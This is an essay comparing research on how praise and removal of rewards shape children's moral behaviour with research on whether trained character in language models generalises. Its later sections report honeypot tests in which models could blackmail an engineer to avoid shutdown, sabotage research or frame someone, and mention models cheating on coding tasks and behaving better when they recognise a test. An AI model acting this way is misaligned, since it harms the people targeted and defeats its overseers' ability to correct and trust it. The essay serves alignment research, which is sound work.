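A child who had become more concerned about other people should not lose that concern because she dropped something. If the noun instead gave her a flattering view of herself, a failure would threaten that view, and she could protect it by avoiding situations that test it again. Research on school ability shows the same pattern. Corpus and Good (2020), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, explain that a child who takes success to mean she is smart may take failure to mean she is dumb. They attribute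 some of this vulnerability to generic statements such as "You are good at math", which imply a permanent quality, whereas "You did a good job in math" describes one occasion.

Corpus and Good also cite research that links praise for the person to more cheating. If an adult calls a child clever, without mentioning honesty, and the child then cheats to keep looking clever, the label has changed her behaviour on a different kind of task but has not made her honest or clever. Transfer to a new task is therefore not enough to show that a child has acquired the trait in the label.

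The setback result could also mean that children still care about people but conclude they are bad at helping, and so leave difficult jobs to someone else. The lower ratings of ability fit this reading well. An easy job that benefits only the adult would distinguish this explanation from a loss of interest in being a helper, because only a child who still cares should do it.

The setbacks were also somewhat artificial. Young, in *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning*, notes that the experimenter always responded neutrally, saying for instance that she could put the things away later. A parent might have comforted the child or pointed out that the job was hard. The results show how a noun can affect four-year-olds when nobody helps them interpret a failure, but at home someone probably does help most of the time.

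Labels can also fail before any setback. Henderlong and Lepper describe a child who hears that she is an angel, remembers stealing cookies, and decides that the praise can't be true. A child can refute sweeping praise more easily than praise for something she knows she did. They also report arguments that children under about seven take praise more literally, so a label that convinces a five-year-old could strike a ten-year-old as flattery.

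### What changed in the child?

When a label does change what a child does on a new task, at least four things could explain it. The child may have come to care more about other people. She may have come to see herself as a helper and want to live up to that, or she may want to please the adult who labeled her. She may also have learned a broader rule, such as "help whenever you can". The table shows what each explanation predicts if the experimenter changes one thing. "Effect" means the extra help that children give after a label, and bold marks predictions that differ from those of the first explanation.

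| Change to the experiment | Cares more | Sees herself as a helper | Wants to please this adult | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new adult runs the later task | Effect remains | Effect remains | **Effect disappears** | Effect remains |
| The comparison group hears the broad rule, said just as warmly | Effect remains | Effect remains | **Effect disappears** | **Effect disappears** |
| The child fails at helping | Effect remains | **Effect shrinks or reverses** | Unclear | Effect remains |
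| The usual help would do harm | Holds back | **May help anyway** | Depends on the adult | **Helps anyway** |

Existing experiments fill in some of this table. The second helper experiment used a new adult, which counts against a wish to please one particular person. The comparison between noun and verb is close to the control in the second row, because both wordings mention helping in general. It counts against a broader rule as the whole explanation. The setback studies count against a more caring disposition, although a loss of confidence could have hidden one. A changed self-image fits all three results best, at least for preschool children. Grusec and Redler's eight-year-olds may have been different, and a noun heard before an act may not work in the same way as a conclusion drawn from an act.

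In *Thinking of me*, an activity that made seven- and eight-year-olds focus on themselves reduced both sharing and helping. So if labels make children more generous, self-focus alone does not explain it, and what the children think about themselves must matter.

Praise may also teach children what other people expect. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* reports that people who see someone praise an act infer that it is uncommon and optional. A child who hears that giving marbles was good might conclude that she didn't have to give them. Praise for character could then look effective only because praise for the act reduced giving. Including a group that receives no praise tests this possibility. Grusec and Redler's results count against it, since children praised for the act donated more than the control group.

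The choice of new task matters as much as the choice of control group. If nearly every child will do the task, a label has little room to increase helping, and researchers can't tell a child with a new trait from one who has learned nothing. In *Commitments to help by children*, Cialdini, Eisenberg and colleagues got some children to promise to sort papers for children in hospital. When the children later learned that they would have to give up their breaks to do it, virtually all of them agreed, whether or not they had promised.

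A new recipient can be a harder test than a new object. In *The effect of language on prosocial behaviors in preschool children*, Somogyi, Tran and colleagues (2020) introduced the same woman to 85 children in Paris and Budapest as either a local or a foreigner who didn't speak their language. She then needed their help or participation in five tasks that involved no speech, such as reaching a dropped clothespin or bouncing a ball on a cloth held by two people. Four-year-olds responded to her equally well in both roles, but five-year-olds needed more prompting when she was foreign. If a label made five-year-olds help the foreigner as readily as the local, that would be better evidence of a broad effect than help with four tidying jobs for a familiar kind of adult, because the label would have overcome a limit that children of that age normally show.

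None of this fully separates a caring disposition from a self-image, because a child who wants to be a helper usually does what a caring child does. The two differ when the most caring thing to do doesn't look like help. For example, a younger boy may be struggling with his shoelaces but want to manage by himself. A child who cares about what he wants will leave him alone, while one who is eager to be a helper may take over. Removing the audience can help distinguish both from a child who only wants approval, though children can also act on a self-image in private. Asking children what they think of themselves can show whether the label registered, but not whether it caused the help.

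An experimenter could combine the shoelace case with the four remarks about marbles and still need only a manageable number of children. Suppose the remark about the child raises general kindness by half a standard deviation more than the remark about the act, and the later test averages four different tasks. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the experimenter would need about 126 children in each of the two groups, or roughly 250 in all. The experimenter would also need a group that heard no remark, and more children to find out whether the answer changes between the ages of five and ten.

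## Does children's behaviour last when rewards and adults are absent?

A child who has learned "help when the teacher will praise you" should stop helping once nobody offers praise. A removal test checks for this by taking away a cue that a narrow rule would depend on, such as a reward, a request or an adult's presence, and seeing whether the behaviour continues. The task stays much the same, whereas transfer tests given after a label use a different task. Psychologists use removal tests to look for internalisation, the process by which behaviour first produced by outside pressure comes to persist without it.

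A removal test needs a comparison group, because children also stop doing things when they get tired or bored. Children who never had the cue show how much the behaviour would have changed anyway.

### Helping after the rewards stop

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 36 German toddlers. An experimenter at a desk repeatedly dropped objects, such as a pen or a paper ball, and reached for them without success. When a child in the reward group handed an object back, she said "For this, you get a cube", and the child could drop the cube into a machine that jingled. In the second group, she thanked and praised the child. In the third, neutral group, she took the object and carried on without speaking. This phase lasted until the child had helped five times.

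At this point the groups looked alike, having needed between 5.3 and 6.2 opportunities, on average, to help five times. The experimenter then stopped giving cubes and praise and dropped different objects in nine trials. A musical toy in the opposite corner gave the children an attractive alternative to helping. The neutral group still helped on 89% of trials and the praise group on 81%, but the reward group helped on only 53%.

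Once the cubes were taken away, the reward group helped much less than the neutral group. The neutral group should have helped least if toddlers helped only for what they got out of it, and the two groups should have helped equally if the cubes had merely added a second reason to help. Warneken and Tomasello infer that the children began with a motive of their own and that the reward partly replaced it. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. In the best-known example, from 1973, children aged three to five who enjoyed drawing drew less after they had drawn for a promised reward.

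Disappointment could also explain the result. A toddler who has just earned five cubes and then gets none may be annoyed with the experimenter and help less than a toddler who never expected a cube. A later test with a new experimenter would make it easier to separate the two explanations, since a child has no reason to be annoyed with someone who never gave her cubes. Even the rewarded children had not learned only "help for cubes", because 10 of the 12 still helped at least once without them.

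The result applies to toddlers who were already keen to help. Another 18 children never reached five acts of help, 13 of whom never helped at all. Warneken and Tomasello note that rewards undermine a motive only where it is already strong, and might encourage children who are shy or reluctant. The finding about praise is less secure than the one about cubes. With 12 children in each group, the figures are compatible with praise having lowered later helping by 31 percentage points or raised it by 15.

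### Helping when the recipient cannot see

The toddlers in the neutral group got no reward, but the person they helped could see them. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (Hepach, Haberl and colleagues, 2016) reports a study that included a condition in which the adult could not see the child. In this study, the paper's first, 144 children aged 18 months stood on one side of a box. When a ball went in from the adult's side, it came back to her only if the child lifted a handle. For half the children, the adult dropped the ball by accident and reached for it in distress. For the others, she threw it in as part of a game. The adult was either familiar and friendly, unfamiliar and ignoring the child, or unfamiliar and hidden behind a curtain. The table gives the share of children who lifted the handle at least once in the first two trials.

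| | Friendly adult | Adult ignoring the child | Adult behind a curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult needs the ball | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Adult is playing | 71% | 58% | 38% |

The game is a useful control because children played less with a hidden stranger. They must therefore have noticed the curtain, so a failure to notice it cannot explain why helping stayed level. But the last column weakens the conclusion, because when the adult was hidden, exactly as many children lifted the handle for one who was playing as for one who needed the ball. If 38% of children would lift an interesting handle anyway, the helping figures would be the same even if none of them cared about the adult's problem. Boys also lifted it more than girls in both versions, perhaps because they liked the lever more.

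The second study deals with this problem. An adult arranged toy animals on a table and told the child where the last one would go, but a colleague called her away before she could place it. Someone outside the room then pulled a hidden string, making the toy fall to the floor. Of 16 children whose adult had left the room, 12 put the toy back on the table. Of 16 whose adult was still in the room but facing away, 10 did. In a control group, the adult had said before leaving that she did not want the toy there, and only 4 of 16 children put it back. If the children had just been tidying up, they would have put the toy back equally often in both groups whose adult had left, so what the adult wanted must have mattered.

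These groups are also small, so the 12 and the 10 don't rule out that the adult's absence lowered helping by about 20 percentage points. A parent sat in the room throughout, facing away, so the children were not strictly alone. Hepach and colleagues call this immediate anonymity, meaning nobody could see the help as it happened, and distinguish it from a guarantee that nobody would ever find out. That difference probably means little to a toddler, but it matters more from about age five, when, according to research they cite, children start to manage their reputations and may give less when nobody will know.

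### Willing and reluctant obedience

Neither experiment shows whether behaviour lasts when an adult has had to demand it. Toddlers like handing back pens, but few want to clear up toys. In studying such demands, the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska distinguished two kinds of obedience. In committed compliance, a child takes up the mother's wishes eagerly, as if they were the child's own. In situational compliance, the child cooperates only while the mother keeps up the pressure.

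*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) reports on 108 children in Iowa, observed at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Each mother asked her child to clear up a large pile of toys and forbade the child to touch a shelf of very attractive ones. Coders judged the child's behaviour in 30-second segments. During the clean-up, they recorded committed compliance when a child picked up toys eagerly and moved from one pile to the next without a reminder, and situational compliance when a child worked half-heartedly or only after the mother stepped in. With the forbidden shelf, they recorded committed compliance when a child looked but did not touch, or said something like "no-no toys", and situational compliance when a child stopped touching when told but soon hovered around the shelf again.

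The mother then left. At 33 and 45 months, children had five minutes to finish the clean-up alone. At every age, they also spent eight minutes near the forbidden toys with a dull sorting job. After the first minute, a woman they didn't know came in, played with three of the toys for a minute and left.

Committed compliance predicted what children did alone, but situational compliance did not. With both demands combined, committed compliance at 33 months correlated at 0.40 with cleaning up when alone and at 0.28 with leaving the toys alone, compared with −0.06 and 0.01 for situational compliance. At 45 months, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.27 for committed compliance, and −0.04 and −0.06 for situational compliance. *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, an earlier study by Kochanska and Aksan, also found that only committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalisation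 at preschool age.

Combining the scores obscures how specific the behaviour was. The next table separates the two demands and pairs measures taken at the same age.

| Committed compliance with the mother | Behaviour alone | At 33 months | At 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing up | Clearing up | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Clearing up | Leaving the toys | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Leaving the toys | Leaving the toys | 0.34 | 0.38 |
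| Leaving the toys | Clearing up | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A child who cleared up willingly was likely to continue alone, but was hardly more likely than others to resist the forbidden toys. Even while the mother was there, children who willingly met one demand did not tend to do the same for the other. At 33 months the correlation was −0.03, or about −0.05 after correcting for noise with the method used for the honesty tests. The children had apparently internalised something, but it looks more like two separate rules than a general willingness to do what their mothers wanted. Hartshorne and May found the same pattern for honesty in much older children.

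Kochanska and colleagues point out that they used only one task for each kind of demand, so the clean-up results may only reflect how much each child liked clearing up. They could control for interest in the forbidden toys, but not for liking the clean-up. Children also cleaned up alone right after cleaning up with their mother, so a child in a helpful mood would have done well at both. Mood cannot explain the correlations across time, though these are weaker. Willing clean-up at 33 months correlated at 0.28 with cleaning up alone a year later, and the corresponding correlation for the forbidden toys was 0.23.

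The study also cannot show that the mothers' demands produced the behaviour. Children who were more fearful at 22 months, for example when faced with odd masks, were more willing to leave the toys alone at 33 months (0.39), but no more willing to clear up (0.02). A cautious child might keep away from the shelf whether or not the mother was there, without having accepted her rule. Kochanska and colleagues found that compliance was still linked to how children behaved when alone after adjusting for how forcefully the mothers exerted control, but they did not include fearfulness in that analysis.

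Children who obey willingly may behave well when alone because of their self-image. Kochanska, in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, proposed that these children come to see themselves as good, and that this view then guides what they do. She followed 74 children to the age of 56 months and found support for the idea for prohibitions, but only among boys. The children who heard about being "a helper" may also have been living up to a self-image.

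### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began instead to ask children to imagine that no authority forbade an act. In his moral-conventional task, an interviewer describes a child who breaks a rule, such as by pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. The interviewer asks whether the act is wrong, then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, if there were no rule against it, or if it happened at another school. The researcher classes the judgement as moral if the child still says the act is wrong, and as conventional if permission makes it acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children respond differently to the two kinds of act by age four. This was strong evidence against the earlier view that young children understand "wrong"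 only as "punished".

The difference between children's moral and conventional judgments can be modest, however. Jambon and Smetana (2017), in *Individual Differences in Prototypical Moral and Conventional Judgments*, interviewed 101 children aged four to six using pictures. Nearly all first said that every act was wrong. After the interviewer described a different teacher who did not mind, 55% of answers still condemned hitting or stealing, compared with 41% for conventional offences such as leaving a backpack on the floor. Some of the children who changed their minds about hitting may have taken "ok" to mean "allowed", which was true under the new teacher.

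A child may say that hitting is wrong even with permission just to be cautious. Jambon and Smetana warn that a child who thinks of morality as adults' rules may find the imagined permission hard to believe, and so still disapprove. They therefore measure the difference between a child's answers about harm and about convention. A cautious child condemns both, so the answers don't differ.

Even a clear gap between a child's judgments of harm and of convention shows only that the child understands some wrongs as independent of authority, and is weak evidence of how the child behaves. Teachers' ratings of how often children used aggression to get what they wanted correlated at only −0.14 with the children's condemnation of permitted harm. When Jambon and Smetana controlled for angry aggression, children who used aggression to get their way distinguished less between harm and convention. When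 they instead controlled for aggression used to get one's way, children prone to angry aggression distinguished more. But teachers' ratings of the two kinds of aggression correlated at 0.78, so both results depend on small differences between the ratings.

Children's sharing shows more directly the gap between what they understand and what they do. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave each child four scented stickers. They asked some children how many they should share with another child, and gave others a real chance to share.

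| Age | Said they should share | Actually shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 5–6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 7–8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Weak willpower does not seem to explain the youngest children's stinginess. When Smith and colleagues asked a separate group of three- and four-year-olds how many stickers they would share, the average answer was 0.9. They knew the norm and knew they would not follow it. These children kept their stickers in full view of the experimenter, so an adult's presence does not always make children behave well.

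Critics of the moral-conventional task mostly question whether it identifies a distinct class of moral judgements, and Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that such a class exists. The more relevant question here is whether judging an act "wrong even if allowed" reveals a concern for other people, and some evidence suggests that it need not. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that adults objected to a dinner guest who spat in his own water before drinking it, even if the host had said it was fine. But when other researchers repeated the study, 71% of participants thought the spitting affected the other guests, so they may have objected out of concern about harm. Orthodox Jewish children judged that no authority could permit certain breaches of religious rules, although they did not think the rules bound everyone. The breaches need not have hurt anyone, and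 the children had presumably learned the rules from adults.

Critics also question the choice of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most studies used familiar playground offences, and that the usual pattern weakened when researchers asked adults about slavery or whipping, though others dispute those studies. The questions also require hypothetical reasoning. Adults who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it. A four-year-old who gives the same answer about school may just be struggling to imagine a different rule.

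### What removal cannot rule out

A test that removes a cue, such as a reward or an adult, rules out only rules that depend on that cue. A child who has learned "toys go in the basket" will still tidy up when her mother leaves, because that rule doesn't depend on her mother being there. A child who tidies up out of habit will too, because the toys on the floor trigger the habit and are still there.

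The experimenter may also fail to remove the cue. Kochanska's mothers were only in the next room, and a three-year-old may well have expected her mother to come back and check the floor. A child who thinks someone will find out is still effectively supervised, as is a model that recognises a test. And when good behaviour stops, the test cannot distinguish a narrow rule from a gated disposition, a trait that shows only under certain conditions.

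Removing rewards or adults is a more informative test when the experimenter also varies what the usual act would achieve. Hepach and colleagues did this by comparing a toy that the absent adult wanted on the table with one that she did not want there. A habit of picking things up would have produced the same behaviour with both. The rule "put things where grown-ups say they go" would still fit the results, because the adult had told the children what she wanted. Ruling that out requires an instruction that conflicts with the adult's purpose. A 2013 study of three-year-olds by Alia Martin and Kristina Olson, which Hepach and colleagues cite, came close to this. When an adult asked for an object that the children knew did not work, the children corrected the request. Creating the same conflict with the adult out of the room would test both for a rule about obeying instructions and for a wish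 to be seen helping.

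## How far does trained character carry into situations a model was not trained on?

When the mothers in Kochanska's research left the room, the toys and the rules about them stayed the same. Language models face larger changes, because people use them for tasks that were not in their training. Out-of-distribution tests measure whether a trained behaviour persists under such changes.

Suppose developers reward a model for admitting uncertainty in chats about health. The table sorts tests of that behaviour into six steps, roughly from nearest to furthest.

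| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | The wording and details | A question about an illness that training never mentioned |
| New domains | The subject | A question about a tax return |
| New formats | The kind of text | A news article or an email instead of a chat reply |
| Tool use | The model acts as well as writing | The model searches files and sends messages on its own |
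| Adversarial pressure | Someone pushes against the behaviour | An instruction to play an overconfident doctor |
| Further training | The model's weights | Fine-tuning on confident wrong answers |

The order is only approximate. Each step removes or opposes a different thing that a narrow rule might depend on, so a model can pass a later step and fail an earlier one. Many tests also combine several steps, which makes a failure hard to trace to any one of them.

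### New prompts and new domains

It is difficult to test thoroughly whether trained character carries over even to ordinary new questions. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for ordinary kinds of question that lead models to break principles such as avoiding sexism. The method describes a category, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, generates many questions that fit it, and scores the tested model's answers. The researchers applied it to seven models and 12 principles, and found failures even on questions where the user was not trying to provoke one. For example, one model offered sexist names when a user planning a graduation party asked for funny names for academic courses.

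Some failures depended on a combination of features in the prompt. Questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims about AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and included a request for a sequential list. A test set in English would miss this. Most fixed tests also miss rare failures. If a model breaks a principle on one question in 10,000, a test with 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that answers a million questions a day will produce about 100 violations daily.

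The spread to new domains is more regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine. They varied the training settings, then measured how often each model behaved this way in that domain and in others. If *p* is the share of such answers in the trained domain and *q* is the share in a new one, the results for each pair of domains fell close to a line:

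Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope *β* is how many standard deviations the new domain moves for each one in the trained domain. A rule tied to the trained subject would give a slope near 0. If the subject made no difference, *β* would be 1 and *α* would be 0.

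Sycophancy came close to that second case, whereas unsafe advice spread less. Among models trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope for unsafe advice was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four models and only 0.16 for the fifth. With a slope of 0.5 and an *α* of −1, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of questions in the trained domain would give them to 31% in the new one.

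A broad rule of agreeing with the user would explain sycophancy's nearly complete spread as well as a trait would, as it would for the sycophantic models that Su and colleagues trained, because testing a model in a new domain removes only the subject matter as a cue.

Mukherjee and colleagues also showed that two models can behave alike in the trained domain and differ outside it. A network computes its answer in successive stages called layers. When the researchers trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Once the models had learned the medical behaviour well, those trained in the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers in other domains than those trained in the first layers, at the same rate of unsafe medical answers. Because the data and the trained behaviour were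 the same, a researcher could not have told from either how broad a lesson each model had learned.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and planning for what could go wrong. They had a language model write conversations in which each trait would be hard to maintain, across 12 domains from health and law to creative writing. In one, a user is about to publish a blog post about turmeric and cannot find a study that the assistant cited earlier. In a good answer, the assistant withdraws the claim. Each conversation had its own marking criteria.

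They then used rewards to train two copies of a model. One copy received OpenAI's standard training data. The other received the same data, except that the new conversations replaced 5% of it. Both copies started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, which makes the first a compute-matched baseline. Any difference between them beyond chance must therefore come from replacing that 5%.

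On unseen conversations like those in its training, the trait-trained model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The more important results came from 53 tests that differed from the training in subject, format and marking. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

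Two more runs were stricter tests of the spread to new domains. In the first, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. In one of these tests, the model gets programming tasks it can pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The second run left out health and science, and the model still improved on tests of health and mental health.

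When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, seven of ten representative tests improved significantly. None did when they used the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, so the conversations alone did not produce the gains. The helpfulness condition resembles the comparison group that the experiments on praise needed, in which children hear equally warm words without the message about character.

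Jagadeesh and colleagues first compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. Scores on different tests correlated at only 0.107 on average, about half the Inquiry's figure for children. They then ran the experiment that Hartshorne and May lacked. Training on health conversations alone still improved scores far outside health, so weak correlations do not rule out broad transfer.

#### Could a simpler rule explain the gains?

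A model that had learned "when in doubt, decline" would do well on many safety tests. The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, on 23.9% of the alignment test questions compared with 13.2%. In everyday chats, its refusal rate was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models only on questions that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

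That average includes seven tests of the trained traits. On the other 13 tests, the average gain is 0.061. The gain is close to zero on a test of scheming (0.002) and on one of deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003). The comparison excludes cases where declining may be the right response, so it could understate the real improvement. Still, a broad rule about declining remains a good explanation for the results on the scheming and deception tests.

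Another possibility is that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. Its average gain on the other 37 must then have been about 11.5 points. The two groups of tests differ in other ways, so recognition may not explain the gap, but 3.6 points is probably the better estimate of the gain in ordinary use.

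It is also debatable how far some of these tests are from the training. A test of cheating in code looks nothing like a chat about turmeric, but both depend on honesty, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis, because they hoped to train a general tendency towards honesty. The overlap does not stop the study from distinguishing a trait from a narrow rule, since a rule about health chats could not reduce cheating in code. However, the study is better evidence that honesty carries over from one subject to another than that training in honesty carries over to other traits, such as generosity.

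#### Pressure and further training

To test adversarial pressure, Jagadeesh and colleagues put an instruction before each question telling the model to play a character, such as a careful medical adviser or one who gives misleading guidance. The table gives average scores on five tests of health and mental health.

| | No added instruction | Told to mislead | Told to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
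| Baseline | 0.395 | 0.144 | 0.483 |
| Trait-trained | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.548 |

The harmful instruction lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The helpful instruction raised both scores by about 0.09. If training had only taught the model to ignore instructions about its character, both instructions should have affected it less than they affected the baseline. The difference was mainly in the harmful instruction's effect, which is closer to what one would expect from a concern for the user.

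The evidence on further training is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their scores fell. On a health test, the trait-trained model lost 0.31 and the comparison model lost 0.35. On a general test of misalignment, the losses were 0.08 and 0.36. The trait-trained model learned the harmful medical behaviour almost as readily, but the harm spread much less. However, the comparison model had no reward training, so Jagadeesh and colleagues note that the protection could come from the beneficial traits or simply from a long period of reward training.

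### Why a good score after training near the test is weak evidence

Most of those tests consist of questions and answers, but models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as email. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests agents with honeypots, scenarios that give the model a goal in a fictional company and an unethical way to reach it. In the best-known honeypot, the model receives evidence that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him.

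In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training to reduce misconduct in these tests. They averaged the results over three honeypots, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misconduct |
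|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of those scenarios and responses | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats that advise users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

For the second row, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts and kept only those in which the model did not take the bait. For the third, they added an instruction while generating the responses, for example to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the more thoughtful responses. Both sets of responses showed the same action, but including the reasons for it reduced misconduct far more.

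The last row is the most surprising because the advice data matched a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. In the advice chats, the model only discusses a dilemma that a user faces, whereas in the honeypots it faces the dilemma itself and has tools to act with. What the model learned from the chats therefore had to carry over to a new format, a new role and tool use.

Even if two kinds of training produce the same score, they do not provide the same evidence. A test changes the odds that a model has a trait, as opposed to a narrow rule, by the ratio

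P(pass | trait) / P(pass | narrow rule)

Suppose a model with the trait would pass 95% of the time. After training on scenarios similar to the test, a model that had learned only "do not take the bait in company dramas" might pass 90% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is about 1.06, so a pass should move someone who began at 50% confidence in the trait to 51%. If the training was so different from the test that a model with a narrow rule would pass only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.75, and a pass should raise confidence from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a near-perfect score can be almost no evidence of the trait when the training resembles the test, since the model is then likely to pass whatever it has learned.

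Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this problem. In their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of that audit. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. These two models differ in many other ways, so the Sonnet 4 experiment is the better controlled comparison.

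The advice chats were effective because of what the responses contained, not because the chats were distant from the test. To produce them, Claude drafted a response to each user and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so having Claude write the responses was not enough. Many of the chats also involved the same temptation as the honeypots, with a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight.

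A model could also pass all three honeypots by learning a broad rule never to break norms in pursuit of a goal, because restraint is the right choice in each. To distinguish that rule from concern for the people involved, the test would need a case in which following the norm hurts someone.

#### Signs of a gate

Two smaller findings in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that some of Claude's good behaviour appeared only when certain cues were present. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour used chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool descriptions to some of those chats and varied the opening instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, honeypot scores improved slightly but significantly faster during training. The absence of tools may have been one of the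 cues that the good behaviour depended on.

The second cue was the name of the AI in the scenario. In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when that AI was called Claude than when it had another name. The model seems to have learned a character that it adopts more fully when the context suggests the character is its own. A narrow rule about chat topics would not produce that difference.

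### Documents about how AI systems behave

Developers can also try to shape character before they train a model on any conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. In a larger version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. With smaller models, they found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards.

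OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) studies midtraining, an extra stage between a model's general training on text and its later training on tasks. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose well in tests of their loyalty or honesty. They trained another on the same number of documents in which AI systems choose badly. The third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

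The effect weakened as the tests became less like the training documents. On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the version trained on good documents scored best, the version trained on neither kind came second, and the version trained on bad documents scored worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. On seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests with agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

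Some results were the opposite of what was expected. On a chat test of concern for human well-being, the version that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AI. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent, which helped the model learn good behaviour later. If so, the model learned something general from the documents other than the character they portrayed.

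Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, obtained much larger effects by combining documents with demonstrations. In their simplest experiment, they gave two copies of a small model documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but for different reasons. The first copy's documents said that good things should be affordable, and the second's cited a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

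The experiment deliberately created the same ambiguity as the lent pencils, then resolved it. The cheese chats were consistent with either value, or with just a preference for certain cheeses. The documents the model had read earlier determined which value it generalised to, so someone who knew only the chats could not have predicted the result. The chats also contributed, because copies that read the documents but skipped the chats generalised less well.

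Li and colleagues then applied the method to honeypots. Documents that explained why an AI system should not fight its replacement, followed by ordinary one-turn chats, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the chats alone reduced it nearly as much. But the second model reached almost the same result without the documents when it was given enough demonstrations that included written reasoning.

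They also varied what the documents said. Starting from five rules, they either explained the values behind each rule or added more detailed rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misconduct. One model's responses twisted a safety rule to justify harm in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the added rules, and 2% with the explanations. Explanations therefore helped the model apply its rules to cases the rules had not described, but adding more rules also helped.

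This suggests that OpenAI's result may have been weak partly because documents mainly affect how a model generalises from later demonstrations of good behaviour, which OpenAI deliberately left out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories helped even when only a general set of chats followed them. The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's described AI systems in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's gave a fuller account of a character and its reasons. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to train the same model on each kind of document, with and without the demonstrations.

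### From chat replies to an agent's emails

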